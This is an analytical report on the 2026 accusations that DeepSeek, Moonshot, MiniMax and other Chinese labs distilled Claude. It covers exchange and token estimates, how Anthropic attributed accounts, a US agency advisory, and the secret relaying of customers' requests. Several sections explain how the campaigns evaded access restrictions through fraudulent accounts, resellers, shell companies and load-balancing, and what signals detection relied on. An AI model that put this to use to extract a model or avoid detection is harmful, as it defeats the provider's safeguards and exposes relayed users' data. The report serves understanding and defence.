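# What DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot sought from 16 million Claude exchanges

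## The February 2026 disclosure and the terms needed to follow it

On 23 February 2026 the American AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using its model Claude to train their own models without permission. Its blog post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. According to Anthropic, the laboratories were after what Claude does best: coding, using software tools, and reasoning through long tasks. The company described three separate campaigns, one per laboratory, and said it could attribute each of them "with high confidence".

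### The companies and their models

Anthropic, a San Francisco company, makes Claude, a family of large language models. These programs take in text and produce text in reply. People use Claude through a chat window, and businesses build it into their own software.

The three laboratories already had strong models, which they release with open weights. This means they publish the numbers that make up each model, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. Claude's weights are secret, and outsiders see only its replies.

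DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, is the best known of the three. It released a general model called V3 in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, which is built on V3 and writes out its reasoning before it answers. R1 seemed to match the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 model at a reported training cost of roughly $6 million, and Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes the alarm and confusion that followed in Washington. By February 2026 DeepSeek's models had reached V3.2.

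Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. It described Kimi K2 in a technical report in July 2025 and had released K2.5 by the time of the announcement. American firms also build on Moonshot's work. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) mentions reports that Composer 2, a model from the coding tool Cursor, started from one of Moonshot's open-weight models.

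MiniMax, a Shanghai company founded in 2021, also makes video-generation tools. It went public in early January 2026, according to The Decoder's *MiniMax M2.5 promises intelligence too cheap to meter*. Its M2 line is aimed at coding and multi-step tasks. M2.5 came out on 12 February 2026, less than two weeks before Anthropic's post, and M2.7 followed on 18 March, according to SemiAnalysis.

Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.5* (2026) gives a rough comparison of the three laboratories' models. On 13 February, the firm's Intelligence Index, a combined score across many tests, rated Kimi K2.5 at 47 and both DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2.5 at 42. GLM-5, from a Chinese laboratory that Anthropic's February post did not name, was the top open-weight model at 50.

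### Why they could not simply buy access

None of the three could open an ordinary account. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and gives national security as its reason. The rule on subsidiaries dates from September 2025, when Anthropic extended its ban to any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from an unsupported region, wherever that organisation operates (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). Anthropic listed distillation among its concerns even then. OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported at the time.

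Anthropic's terms would also prohibit a paying customer in London or Toronto from doing what Anthropic describes. Under clause D.4 of its *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers may not use the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", or help anyone else do so.

This sits a little oddly beside another clause of the same contract, under which customers own Claude's replies, provided they keep to the terms. A company can therefore own a reply, publish it or put it in a product, and still not be free to train a rival chatbot on it. A help page, Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, draws the line at competition. Customers may train a tool that sorts reviews into positive and negative, or one that summarises documents, but they may not train a general-purpose chatbot. (The page also lists "Using Outputs as training targets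 for models" among the forbidden uses, with no qualification. Read literally, that would rule out the permitted tools as well.)

By Anthropic's account, the laboratories got in through resellers that ran large numbers of false accounts.

### The basic vocabulary

A language model reads and writes in tokens, chunks of text that are on average a little shorter than an English word. A model might read the word "unfairly" as three tokens, "un", "fair" and "ly". Each model has a fixed set of tokens, and M2's has 200,064, according to MiniMax's *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). To write, the model picks one token, adds it to the text so far, and picks the next.

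An API (application programming interface) is the paid connection through which software sends requests to a model and receives its replies. For example, a shop might run a program that sends each customer complaint to Claude and saves the draft answer. No one has to type the requests, so the program can send ten thousand almost as easily as one.

Anthropic's post counts exchanges but does not define the term. An exchange probably means one request to Claude together with the reply, such as a request to fix the spelling in a paragraph and the corrected paragraph. A spelling fix may take a few hundred tokens and a review of a large program tens of thousands, so the number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much text the laboratories collected.

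Developers train a model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next across an enormous body of text, including much of the public internet. MiniMax used 29.2 trillion tokens for M2. Post-training then shapes how the model reasons, answers and acts. Given the line "What is the capital of Peru?", a model fresh from pre-training may well continue with another quiz question, because quiz questions often come in lists. After post-training, it answers "Lima". Most of what Anthropic described would be useful in post-training. However, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that text from a stronger model can also be used in pre-training.

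Two post-training methods matter most here. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show the model example answers and adjust it to make each next token of those answers more likely. One example might pair the question "What is three quarters of 60?" with a short worked solution ending in 45. The procedure is the same whether a person or another company's model wrote the solution.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, something scores each attempt, and training pushes the model towards the kinds of attempt that scored well. MiniMax describes such a set-up for M2, in which the model tries to fix a real bug from a public code repository and its score comes from running tests on the repaired program. Tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass, which catches fixes that break something else.

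Many tasks have no test to run. For those, developers can use a reward model, which reads an attempt and scores it. Given two summaries of the same article, it might award 8 out of 10 to the accurate one and 3 to the one with an invented quotation. How good the grader has to be depends on the task. CNAS contrasts checking that 1 + 2 = 3, which takes little ability, with judging whether someone has converted an entire codebase to another programming language and kept every feature working. Developers want the strongest grader they can get for the second task, so a competitor's model can be valuable as a grader even to a laboratory that never trains on its writing.

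An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, calling tools and reading the results. An agent fixing a bug might open the file, run the tests, read the error message, change a line and run the tests again. MiniMax describes jobs that take hundreds of such steps. Each tool result usually goes back to the model as a new request, so fixing a single bug can take dozens of exchanges.

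### What the dispute is about

In distillation, developers use the outputs of a more advanced model, the teacher, to improve a less advanced one, the student (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, gave the committee this explanation in April 2026. Google researchers developed the original form of distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. With today's language models, the word often just means prompting one model to produce training data for another.

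News reports from February 2026 described distillation in two ways, both of which fit Toner's definition. Seetharaman and Arámburo, writing for Reuters, described an established model that evaluates a newer model's answers. A Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026) described one model relying on another's output for training. The established model's grades are also outputs, and developers can train on them through reinforcement learning, just as they train on written answers through supervised fine-tuning.

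Distillation is routine in AI laboratories. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper and faster Gemini Flash models. The image-generation company Black Forest Labs did the same with its premium model, and OpenAI sells customers tools for distilling its models into custom versions. Academics distil commercial models for research, and the companies mostly accept this as long as nobody is building a commercial rival. Anthropic's post calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". Fudan University's commentary *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes much the same point in objecting to the American accusations.

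The dispute is over whether a laboratory may distil a competitor's model when the competitor has forbidden it. Toner classes the alleged conduct as a breach of contract. Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in Fortune's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had alleged a violation of "corporate law", but the company actually alleged a breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions, and it had announced no lawsuits. Whether trade-secret law also applies is unsettled. Toner thinks it might, to the extent that distillation lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data. Just Security, which favours sanctions against the laboratories, concedes that treating a model's outputs as trade secrets would be legally novel.

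Policy writers often call unauthorised distillation "adversarial distillation", but the phrase can mean more than a lack of permission. CNAS uses it only for unauthorised extraction from American systems on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under that adversary's jurisdiction. An American start-up that did the same thing to Claude would break Anthropic's terms but fall outside CNAS's definition.

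Much of the public reaction was unsympathetic to Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that commentators quickly brought up the company's own use of other people's data, including the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay in September 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. That is a fair point about who is entitled to complain, but it has no bearing on whether the three laboratories did what Anthropic says they did.

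### OpenAI's memo of 12 February

Eleven days before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI sent the US House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. Seetharaman and Arámburo, who saw the memo, quote OpenAI as saying that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of OpenAI's models automatically. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

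The suspicion was about a year old by then. OpenAI had begun raising it privately soon after R1 appeared, and had opened an investigation with its partner Microsoft into how DeepSeek obtained its data. In April 2025, the Select Committee called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation of OpenAI's models to create R1. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group close to the Trump administration, quotes that finding in his testimony to the same committee, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026). He also quotes the memo, in which OpenAI reported similar behaviour from "several major Chinese LLM providers" and some university laboratories. OpenAI had also seen the methods grow more elaborate. Its models were now being used to filter training data and replace human graders, as well as to supply answers to copy.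 Google published a report on distillation attempts against its own models on the same day as the memo. Toner judged Anthropic's disclosure the most detailed of the three companies'.

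## How the 16 million exchanges and their targets divided among the three laboratories

MiniMax accounted for more than three quarters of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026, and DeepSeek for less than 1%.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Share | Stated targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 0.9% | Reasoning across diverse tasks; grading answers against rubrics; "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions |
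| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | about 20.5% | Agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; computer-use agents; computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | about 78.5% | Agentic coding; tool use and orchestration |

Each share is the laboratory's count divided by the sum of the three, 16.55 million. A rubric is a written list of criteria for marking an answer. Computer-use agents operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Orchestration means coordinating several tools or agents on one job.

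On these figures, MiniMax sent about 87 exchanges for every one of DeepSeek's and nearly four for every one of Moonshot's. All three counts are minimums, so the shares could be off, though probably not by much. If the true total had reached 17 million, Anthropic would presumably have written "over 17 million", so the counts probably omit fewer than 450,000 exchanges. Even if all of those were Moonshot's, MiniMax's share would fall only to about 76.5%. The counts also exclude any traffic that Anthropic had not traced to a laboratory.

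Anthropic did not say how many of each laboratory's exchanges went to each target, so outsiders cannot tell how many of Moonshot's requests involved images and how many involved code. The only targets listed for MiniMax are coding agents and tool use, so if that list is complete, they account for at least three quarters of all the exchanges. DeepSeek's roughly 150,000 exchanges served two other purposes besides politically safe rewrites, so the rewrites made up less than 1% of the total.

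Anthropic is a little inconsistent about DeepSeek. It first says that each campaign targeted "agentic reasoning, tool use, and coding", but its list for DeepSeek names none of these. "Reasoning capabilities across diverse tasks" could include some coding problems, but nothing in the list suggests agents.

### Accounts, dates and models

The 16.55 million exchanges went through about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 690 per account, but the average differed widely between laboratories. Anthropic gave a rough number of accounts only for Moonshot, which it said used "hundreds". If that means 500, Moonshot averaged about 6,800 exchanges per account, and the other 23,500 accounts, used by DeepSeek and MiniMax, averaged about 560.

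Even that calculation assumes that the laboratories used separate accounts. They may have shared them, because the resellers served many customers at once. One reseller's network had more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed requests meant for training with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic did not say whether its count of 24,000 accounts includes that network. If it does, most of the accounts belonged to a single reseller, and their number reflects the size of its business more than any laboratory's effort.

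Anthropic gave no start or end date for any of the campaigns, so daily rates for February can't be calculated. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have taken a month or a year. The closest Anthropic came to giving a date was saying that it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

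Anthropic did not name that new model or any other version of Claude that the laboratories used. Claude comes in several sizes, and for most purposes replies from Opus, a large and expensive version, would make better training material than replies from Haiku, a small and cheap one. Thirteen million exchanges would therefore be much less useful if they were with Haiku.

### From exchanges to tokens

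Anthropic did not publish the number of tokens either. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open American model Olmo 3, estimated it on the day of the announcement in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. At the same rate, DeepSeek's exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens.

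For scale, Lambert pointed to Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data, which was about 20 billion tokens. The estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax is 7.5 to 20 times as large. Lambert thought it "very reasonable" to make a dataset like Olmo 3's ten times bigger, so the two laboratories could plausibly have used most of that text.

Olmo 3 is a good comparison because its developers published their data and methods in detail and also collected answers from other companies' models. They used DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, both of which have public weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists about 2.27 million fine-tuning examples for the smaller of its two reasoning models. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes a related model, reports 45.4 billion tokens for the same training, including prompts. The developers trained on the data twice. If the 45.4 billion covers both passes, the dataset contains about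 22.7 billion tokens, close to Lambert's round figure, and the average example is about 10,000 tokens long.

MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are nearly six times the number of examples in Olmo 3's set, Moonshot's 3.4 million are one and a half times that number, and DeepSeek's 150,000 are about a fifteenth of it. But not every exchange becomes an example. For many of the programming problems, Olmo 3's developers generated up to 16 answers each and kept those that passed tests. A laboratory that filtered Claude's answers the same way would have discarded some of them.

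Lambert's estimate may also overstate how much new text the laboratories got. The model keeps no memory of earlier API requests, so when an agent makes its tenth request, the software around it usually resends the original instructions, the nine earlier steps and their results. Adding up the tokens in every exchange therefore counts the early steps many times.

An invented example gives an idea of the effect. Suppose an agent works for 40 turns, and each turn adds 750 tokens, made up of a tool result and whatever Claude writes in response. The first exchange contains 750 tokens, the second 1,500, and the fortieth 30,000. Over the whole session, Claude processes

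750 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 750 × 820 = 615,000 tokens.

The finished session record contains only 30,000 distinct tokens (40 × 750). The average exchange is about 15,400 tokens long, well inside Lambert's range, but only 750 of them are new.

If all of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges came from sessions like this one, they would amount to 325,000 sessions. Claude would have processed about 200 billion tokens, and MiniMax would have obtained 9.75 billion distinct tokens, about half of Olmo 3's set. Some of those distinct tokens would be tool results, such as the contents of files, which Claude did not write.

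The 40 turns and 750 tokens in this example are made up, and Anthropic has published nothing to check them against. If every turn adds the same amount of text, a session of n turns inflates the count by a factor of (n + 1)/2, which is 5.5 for ten turns and about 100 for two hundred. A single question and answer causes no inflation. The example also assumes that Anthropic counts each request separately. If one "exchange" were a whole session, Lambert's figures would be about right.

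Requests are also much longer than replies in real traffic. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of billions of requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to more than 300 models from many companies. It found that the average request had grown to over 6,000 tokens, while the average reply was about 400. Programming requests often exceeded 20,000 tokens. At 400 tokens per reply, Moonshot's and MiniMax's 16.4 million exchanges would contain about 6.6 billion tokens of Claude's writing. That estimate is probably too low, since someone collecting training data would tend to ask for longer answers than an ordinary customer does.

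Lambert's figure of 10,000 or more tokens per exchange would suit long written-out reasoning, and Olmo 3's examples are about that length. It suits coding agents, MiniMax's main target, less well, at least as a measure of new text. The two larger campaigns therefore probably produced closer to ten billion tokens of new text than several hundred billion.

Repeated history also affects the comparison between MiniMax and DeepSeek. Grading an answer or rewriting a sensitive question usually takes one request. If most of DeepSeek's exchanges were like this, it collected up to 150,000 separate pieces of work, against MiniMax's 325,000 sessions in the example. The ratio would shrink from 87 to 1 to about 2 to 1, although a 40-turn coding session is much more work than a single grade.

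### The September 2026 counts

Seven months later the ranking looked very different. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February and gave counts for five of them. The newcomers were the e-commerce company Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models; Zhipu, which makes the GLM models and calls itself Z.ai abroad; the phone maker Xiaomi; and the AI company SenseTime.

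| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.64 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 864,000 |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | no figure | | |
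| SenseTime | no figure | | |

Each daily average is the count divided by the number of days in its period, with "between May and July" taken to mean all 92 days. The five counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Shares of that sum would mean little because the periods differ, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also pointed out.

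The difference matters most for DeepSeek. Its two weeks in July may have been unusually busy, or they may be all that Anthropic could trace. If DeepSeek sent nothing in the rest of the three months, it averaged about 132,000 exchanges a day from May to July, roughly half of Moonshot's average. If it kept up the July pace throughout, it sent nearly 80 million exchanges, more than three times Moonshot's total.

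DeepSeek's place has changed under either assumption. In the February figures, Moonshot had almost 23 exchanges for each of DeepSeek's. In the September figures it had fewer than two, even though those figures cover three months of Moonshot's traffic and only two weeks of DeepSeek's. At its July rate, DeepSeek would have reached its entire February count of 150,000 exchanges in little more than four hours. In Interconnects, Lambert had attributed the February traffic to a small team that much of DeepSeek probably knew nothing about, but that explanation is harder to believe for 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks.

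The September counts also include different kinds of traffic. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and collected exchanges for training. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. If those ten days were typical, relayed requests made up around an eighth of Moonshot's traffic. Anthropic gave no such figure for DeepSeek. Zhipu mostly used Claude to clean up reasoning text it had already collected, so much of its count is reworked material.

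Alibaba sent far more exchanges than anyone else. At its peak, it sent nearly 3 million in a day through more than 3,500 accounts. At that pace, it would have matched the February total for all three laboratories in under six days.

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, who lead the two parties on the Senate Banking Committee. Anthropic wrote that Alibaba's campaign involved more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

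The June and September counts overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The June count averages 640,000 exchanges a day. Even if all 28.8 million of those exchanges fell in May or later, the September count leaves about 122 million for the eight weeks from 6 June to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its pace after 5 June, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to it.

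MiniMax had by far the largest count in February and none in September, but it may not have stopped. Anthropic reported that MiniMax had used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and inferred that MiniMax wanted the customers' exchanges as training data. SenseTime used transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. In both cases the requests came from users with their own purposes, so it is hard to say how many belong in a laboratory's count, and a laboratory with a low count, or none, could still hold a great deal of Claude's writing.

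In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%. EconoTimes adds that the number of reasoning tokens extracted fell by a factor of 10 to 100. Neither figure measures the number of exchanges, so the laboratories could have sent as many requests as before and got less from each.

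## How Anthropic inferred who was asking and why

Anthropic could see the prompts sent to Claude, but the accounts were under false names and the laboratories reached them through resellers. To accuse a laboratory of distillation, Anthropic had to show that many accounts were coordinated, that one laboratory was behind them, and that it wanted the replies for training. The purpose is the hardest of these to show, because people who test Claude or write software with it can produce very similar traffic.

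### Which accounts belonged together

Anthropic found identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across DeepSeek's accounts. It compared this to load balancing, in which a website spreads its visitors over several servers so that none slows down. By spreading its requests over many accounts, DeepSeek could send more of them, keep going if it lost an account, and attract less attention.

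Moonshot's accounts were of several types and reached Claude by several routes, which Anthropic says made them harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic does not explain how it connected them, and it published nothing about how it linked MiniMax's accounts to each other.

A shared payment card suggests that the same people ran two accounts, but those people may be resellers. In one example from Anthropic's September report, Alibaba used two large pools of false accounts, and some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In another case, which didn't involve distillation, an account that had produced a scientist's grant application belonged to a reseller. It had passed on tens of thousands of messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. To tell one reseller's customers apart, Anthropic needed evidence from the individual requests.

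### Which laboratory was behind them

Most of that evidence was request metadata, the information that accompanies a request's text. It typically includes the time, the network address and the program that sent the request. Anthropic also cites "infrastructure indicators", presumably signs that requests came from particular servers or systems. It gives no examples of either.

Anthropic used the metadata to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek, and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For example, a request might carry an unusual user name that a senior Moonshot engineer also used on a public code-sharing site. One such match might be a coincidence, but several at the same company would be hard to explain by chance. Anthropic does not say how many matches it found. The evidence is also compatible with a small team acting on its own, because a researcher's name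 does not show who approved the work.

Anthropic mentions no individuals at MiniMax. It relied on metadata and infrastructure, then compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product roadmap. The timing is weak evidence by itself because MiniMax releases models so often. M2.5 came out in February 2026 and M2.7 five weeks later, so a burst of traffic at almost any time would come shortly before a release. The infrastructure evidence may be much stronger, but outsiders cannot judge it. The published case is least specific about MiniMax, which sent more than three quarters of the exchanges, although it is most specific about DeepSeek, which sent less than 1%.

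Other companies supplied some corroboration. Anthropic says that "in some cases" industry partners saw the same behavior from the same actors on their own platforms, but it names neither the partners nor the cases. OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion about DeepSeek in its memo of 12 February, which also traced accounts to DeepSeek employees. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) lists all three laboratories among the firms that OpenAI and Anthropic had accused by April, without distinguishing OpenAI's accusations from Anthropic's.

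Metadata can also be lost on the way because some intermediaries automatically obscure it, according to a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns that the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September 2026. Anthropic could identify people only when the metadata arrived intact.

### Why Anthropic concluded that the purpose was training

Anthropic points to the volume of the requests, their repetitive structure, and their focus on a few abilities that are valuable in training. Its example, which approximates prompts it saw many times, begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and asks for insights from real data, with the reasoning set out in full. An ordinary user might send such a prompt, but Anthropic describes variations of it arriving tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same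 narrow ability.

An ordinary business could produce some of the same patterns. Software that uses Claude normally sends the same instructions with every request, so a company selling automated sales reports might send a prompt like this one 50,000 times a month. The hundreds of accounts are also weak evidence, since a reseller may spread any customer's requests over many accounts. The variations in wording are stronger evidence, because a business tends to settle on one wording that works, whereas someone building a training set wants many, so that the student model doesn't learn to respond to only one.

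Testing a rival's model can also look similar. Suppose a laboratory gives Claude 500 programming tasks and each takes 100 steps. One run produces 50,000 exchanges, all in the same format and about coding. Three runs would equal DeepSeek's February count, so volume alone cannot rule out testing in DeepSeek's case. MiniMax would have needed 260 runs, far more than anyone needs to evaluate a competitor's model.

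The content of DeepSeek's requests is better evidence of their purpose than the number of requests. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind completed answers, and to produce politically safe alternatives to sensitive questions. Neither would help DeepSeek much in evaluating Claude, and both produce text that a developer could train on directly. The purpose of the grading requests is less clear, because a laboratory might have Claude grade its own model's answers only to measure progress, and those requests would look the same to Anthropic as requests made for training.

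For MiniMax, the most serious alternative explanation is that its engineers were using Claude to write the company's software. If an engineer's coding agent makes 500 requests in a working day, 200 engineers would reach 13 million in 130 working days, or about six months. The request rate and headcount are invented, but not absurd, and the work would involve the coding and tool use that Anthropic reported. MiniMax's quick move to a new Claude model also fits this explanation, since programmers want the latest version too. The agencies say that MiniMax did use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to generate, analyse and refine code for internal projects.

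Engineering is still not a good explanation for the whole campaign. Engineers fixing their own company's software would send varied requests about a limited set of programs, while someone collecting training data would send standard instructions with many unrelated tasks. Anthropic could see which pattern the requests followed. Its description of repetitive, narrowly focused prompts suggests training data collection, but it covers all three campaigns together, and Anthropic published no MiniMax prompt.

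Finally, some requests may have come from a reseller's other customers. Resellers are common. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian District where, according to one occupant, six of roughly 30 tenants sell Chinese customers access to models such as Claude. Anthropic knew that resellers mixed this traffic with requests meant for training, but it has not said whether it attributed requests individually or by account. If it attributed them individually, the mixing would have little effect on its counts, but if it attributed whole accounts, it may have counted other customers' requests as the laboratories' own.

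Later cases show how Anthropic could sometimes tell directly from the requests what the data was for. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, according to Anthropic's September report. Zhipu had Claude score and filter training data. Anthropic may have seen similar requests from MiniMax in February, which would explain why it referred so confidently to "the model it was training", but it did not say so.

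Outsiders have very little to check, because Anthropic published no request logs, account lists, network addresses or researchers' names, and the one prompt it printed is an approximation. It did share technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Anthropic has good reason to keep such details private, since they would show the laboratories how to avoid detection. Still, the September report lists web domains and a network address for a Chinese studio that ran fake dating apps, but nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it argued in February that the campaigns strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

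### The joint advisory of 8 September 2026

The three agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. They accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, Zhipu and StepFun, another Shanghai developer. Anthropic's September list omits StepFun and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime.

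The advisory covers OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and SpaceX's Grok as well as Claude, and the agencies list the models each laboratory drew on.

| Laboratory | Period | Models it was improving | American models it drew on | Abilities or uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | R1, V3 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1; GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Mini, GPT-4 Nano, GPT-5; Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview; Grok 4 | Legal work, rule-driven API tasks, writing from drafted reasoning, agents, question answering, coaching and assistance, "functional creation", creative and occupational writing, supervised fine-tuning |
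| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4, 4.5 and 4.5 Thinking, Opus 4.1, Fable 5; GPT-3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-oss-20b; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Image, Nano Banana; Grok Code Fast-1 | Software engineering, mathematics, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | M2 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Written-out reasoning, software engineering, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning |

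At least eight of the twelve American models listed for DeepSeek, including all four versions of Claude, came out after DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Three of the eight (Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) appeared in August and September 2025, which is late even for "mid-2025". The agencies may have meant the whole R1 and V3 families, since DeepSeek kept updating both during 2025. But the list cannot be evidence that Claude helped train either model as first released.

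Moonshot's list also has some odd entries. GPT-oss-20b is an open-weight model, so Moonshot didn't need false accounts to use it. Nano Banana is the popular name of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image, which the agencies list separately. These entries suggest that someone assembled the list from several sources without editing it, but they don't make the accusation false.

A larger discrepancy concerns Fable 5, a Claude model more powerful than the Opus versions. The agencies said Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Two days later, Anthropic reported that only one of its distillation cases had involved a model of that class, and the only Fable attempt it described was one that Zhipu gave up. The agencies may know something Anthropic did not publish, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

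The advisory also differs from Anthropic's February lists of what the laboratories wanted. It adds agents, legal work and creative writing for DeepSeek, and written-out reasoning for MiniMax. It omits DeepSeek's politically safe rewrites and does not mention rubric grading by name. The advisory covers other American models and earlier dates, so both accounts can be right.

It is hard to say how much the advisory corroborates Anthropic's account. Its entries on these three laboratories do not explain how the agencies got their information, and Anthropic had been sharing its indicators with authorities since February, so the two accounts of Claude may rest on the same evidence. The claims about GPT, Gemini and Grok probably draw on other companies' records, so they would better support the general pattern. NSA, CISA and FBI go further and call distillation the "critical core" of these companies'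 development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That inference is weak because the scale of a campaign shows how much a laboratory wanted the data but doesn't establish how much the data improved its models.

### Real customers' requests

Anthropic's September report described relayed requests, a kind of collection that its February post had not covered. When customers sent requests to Kimi, Moonshot forwarded them to Claude through false accounts and returned Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them.

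Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days, the vast majority of them to Opus. They went through a network of 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. Each account averaged about 56 requests, or fewer than six a day, which is light use even for one person, so no limit on individual accounts would have caught the relaying.

DeepSeek was more selective. It looked for customers using its models through coding tools such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and relayed requests from some of them to Opus. Claude Code can run on other companies' models, so a programmer could use Anthropic's tool while paying DeepSeek for the model. Anthropic says these customers, too, were probably unaware of the switch.

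林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, distinguishes relaying from distillation. Relaying uses Claude to answer a customer's question, while distillation trains another model to answer such questions by itself. A company could relay questions without distilling, simply to make its product look better. However, Anthropic has fairly direct evidence that both companies kept parts of Claude's replies. In new sessions, they submitted pieces of earlier replies and tried to recover the reasoning behind them, which they could not have done without saving those pieces.

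A laboratory that writes its own prompts has to decide in advance which abilities it wants and then invent tasks that call for them. Customers bring tasks that nobody at the laboratory would have thought of, with real code, missing information and badly worded instructions, and they reply when an answer does not work. By relaying these requests to Claude, Moonshot and DeepSeek could collect its responses while the customers paid for the service. A list of targeted abilities describes this material poorly, because the customers chose the subjects.

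The exchanges also contained a great deal of confidential material. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic judged likely to have links to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about one person from a camera archive and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. The archive covered hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military facilities. An engineer at a large state-owned company exposed internal code and working login credentials from several Chinese firms. Through DeepSeek, Anthropic received the specifications of a Chinese technology company's main AI programme, credentials for a Russian government database, and work on a police system that uses national ID numbers to check people's movements against police records.

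These examples help support the claim of secret relaying, because a military analyst in China seems unlikely to knowingly send such footage to an American company. Someone other than Moonshot could in theory have passed Claude off as Kimi, but Claude generally costs more, so an independent reseller would lose money by doing so.

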